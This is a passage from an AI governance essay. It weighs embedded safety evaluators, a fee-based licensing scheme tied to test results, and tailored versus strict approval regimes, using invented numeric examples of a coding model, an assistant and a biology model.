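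Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found it much more restrictive than what he had pledged. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

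These arrangements are voluntary, and the public sees only part of the results. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason to keep evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator. A law could require that evaluators get access, that the regulator receive the full report, and that the public receive a redacted version.

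The evaluators' independence, capacity and security are also concerns. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor that might sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Permanent teams of six at ten developers would require 60 evaluators, and few people have the right skills. Money may be less of an obstacle, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR also disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but evaluators with deep access to several developers would be an attractive target.

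Embedded evaluators see the whole company, so they suit the common minimum better than they suit decisions about a single release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* similarly assessed developers, including their most capable internal models, and METR designed the exercise to run periodically whether or not anyone was releasing a model.

### A licence that only safe developers would buy

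Singh and colleagues propose a way to regulate models that officials can test only from outside. A developer pays an entry fee, C, for a licence that limits what it can earn. The limit depends on how the developer's model performs in tests, up to a maximum of R. The regulator sets the terms so that a developer with an unsafe model expects to earn no more than the fee and stays out, while one with a safe model expects to earn more and enters.

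For example, suppose the fee is $15 million and a developer earns $250 million if its model passes a test and nothing if it fails. If unsafe models pass at most 6% of the time, their developers can expect to earn at most 0.06 × $250 million = $15 million, which only covers the fee. A safe model that passes 80% of the time earns $200 million on average. The fee therefore deters developers who know their models are unsafe from applying.

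The paper proves that such a scheme can work perfectly only if mixing unsafe models never produces one that counts as safe, a condition many checklists do not meet. Technically, the unsafe patterns of test results must form a "credal set", a closed and convex set of probability distributions.

Suppose a law requires a model to give dangerous answers to fewer than 10% of hacking questions and fewer than 10% of biology questions. One model fails on 15% of hacking questions and 3% of biology questions, and another fails on 3% of hacking questions and 15% of biology questions. Neither complies, but a developer that sends each question to one of them at random gets 9% on both subjects and passes. An attacker can repeat a question until the model with the higher failure rate on that subject answers it.

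A limit on the average of the two rates would stop a mixture of unsafe models from passing. At a limit of 8%, both models and their mixture would fail, since all three average 9%. However, a model that failed on 14% of hacking questions and no biology questions would pass with an average of 7%. The regulator could instead ban every mixture of unsafe models, but it would then reject some models that genuinely meet both requirements.

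The experiments are small. In one, two models learned to tell land birds from water birds, but the unsafe model relied on the background of the photograph. The safe model's licence grew to the maximum of 250, while the unsafe model never recovered its fee of 15.

For frontier AI, the idea fits common failures better than catastrophes, because showing with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a million uses takes about three million tests without a failure. A developer that cares more about beating its rivals than about profit might also pay the fee and enter anyway.

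### Three invented models

The coding model in this example is cheap and has close substitutes. The assistant has tens of millions of users. The biology model has only 2,000, but it might help someone make a weapon.

Each model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw and otherwise does no additional harm. If the flaw exists, the true harm is ten times the estimate. If the biology model had the flaw and anyone could use the model, there would be a 0.6% chance each month of a $100 billion attack. Limiting the model to vetted users would remove 95% of that risk and 10% of the model's value.

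| $ million a month | Coding model | Assistant | Biology model, open to all | Biology model, vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus V | 4 | 300 | 15 | 13 |
| Profit π | 1 | 100 | 15 | 14 |
| Social value S | 5 | 400 | 30 | 27 |
| Expected harm | 0.3 | 60 | 60 | 3 |
| Class | Standard | Contested | Restricted | Contested |
| Average net gain | 4.7 | 340 | −30 | 24 |
| Net gain if harm is ten times the estimate | 2 | −200 | −570 | −3 |

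The coding model goes on sale immediately. Its developer meets the common minimum and pays for any proven harm. If the estimate of expected harm is ten times too low, the model belongs in the contested class, but allowing its sale was still right. No finding about this flaw would change that decision, so the regulator shouldn't spend money looking for it.

The assistant goes first to 5% of its users while the regulator investigates. Finding out whether the flaw exists is worth 0.1 × $200 million = $20 million a month, far more than for the other two. If the flaw exists, a full release loses $200 million a month, but the limited release loses only $10 million. A flaw that helps criminals defraud users would also produce complaints within weeks.

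The regulator needs no proof to stop a public release of the biology model. The developer can still release it to vetted laboratories, because that release qualifies for the contested class. If the estimate is ten times too low, even the vetted release does slightly more harm than good, a net loss of $3 million a month.

That error could last a long time. With vetted users, the flaw would lead to an attack only about once in 280 years, so a clean record would be almost no evidence that the model is safe. Only tests of the model itself could help, and learning whether it is harmful is worth $3 million a month. Most of that value comes from the chance that the model proves harmless and everyone can use it. The true value is probably higher, because S leaves out patients who might benefit from new medicines.

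### One strict rule instead

The strongest uniform alternative is to require approval for every model above a compute threshold. Aviation provides the best evidence for it. *Certified Safe* reports only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. But the FAA has long experience of how aircraft fail, and nobody has that kind of experience with frontier models.

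Suppose approval takes three months, each model would otherwise have a year on the market, and investigators find out whether a model is harmful 80% of the time. A strict regulator approves only models shown to be harmless, and a milder one approves everything not shown to be harmful. The table shows society's total gain from the three models over the year, before testing costs.

| $ million | Tailored regime | Strict approval | Milder approval |
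|---|---|---|---|
| Harm estimates correct | 3,621 | 2,819 | 3,385 |
| Every estimate ten times too low | −380 | 0 | −1,382 |

If the estimates are correct, the tailored regime gains about $800 million more than strict approval, mostly because the assistant stays on sale when an investigation finds nothing. If every estimate is ten times too low, strict approval does better by $380 million. The tailored regime is therefore the better choice unless the chance of that error is above 68%. The $380 million shortfall would fall to about $60 million if complaints exposed the assistant's flaw after a month of full release.

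The milder uniform rule is worse than the tailored regime in both cases. It gives everyone access to the biology model when the investigation fails, so a uniform rule must be strict to protect against catastrophe.

These results assume that the regulator puts each model in the right class. If the biology model's developer got it into the standard class through lobbying or by training it to do well on the tests, most of the tailored regime's advantage would disappear, even if the estimates were correct. If the flaw existed, society would lose $6.8 billion over the year from that model alone. Under strict approval, developers have no lighter class to aim for, although they could still keep a model below the compute threshold.

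A tailored regime may cost regulators about as much as fully testing every model. With 20 releases a year, full tests at $10 million each would cost $200 million. A tailored regime might spend $40 million on classifying the models, $90 million on six contested ones and $50 million on two restricted ones, for a total of $180 million. Most of that money would go to the models where evidence could change a decision.

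Standard models reach the market faster under tailored rules than under strict approval, where the coding model loses a quarter of its year on the market. Strict approval could also delay a safety fix if the law treated the improved version as a new model. The difference is smaller for models in the contested class, and arguing over a model's class could take longer than testing it.

Developers can predict which rules will apply more easily under strict approval than under a tailored regime, because they can calculate their training compute in advance. The result is harder to predict, since even a harmless model fails if the tests are inconclusive. A tailored regime could reduce uncertainty about which rules apply by assigning each model a provisional class before training, when *Certified Safe* would require authorization. The regulator would have to explain any later change, and the developer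 could challenge it in court while the stricter limits stayed in force.
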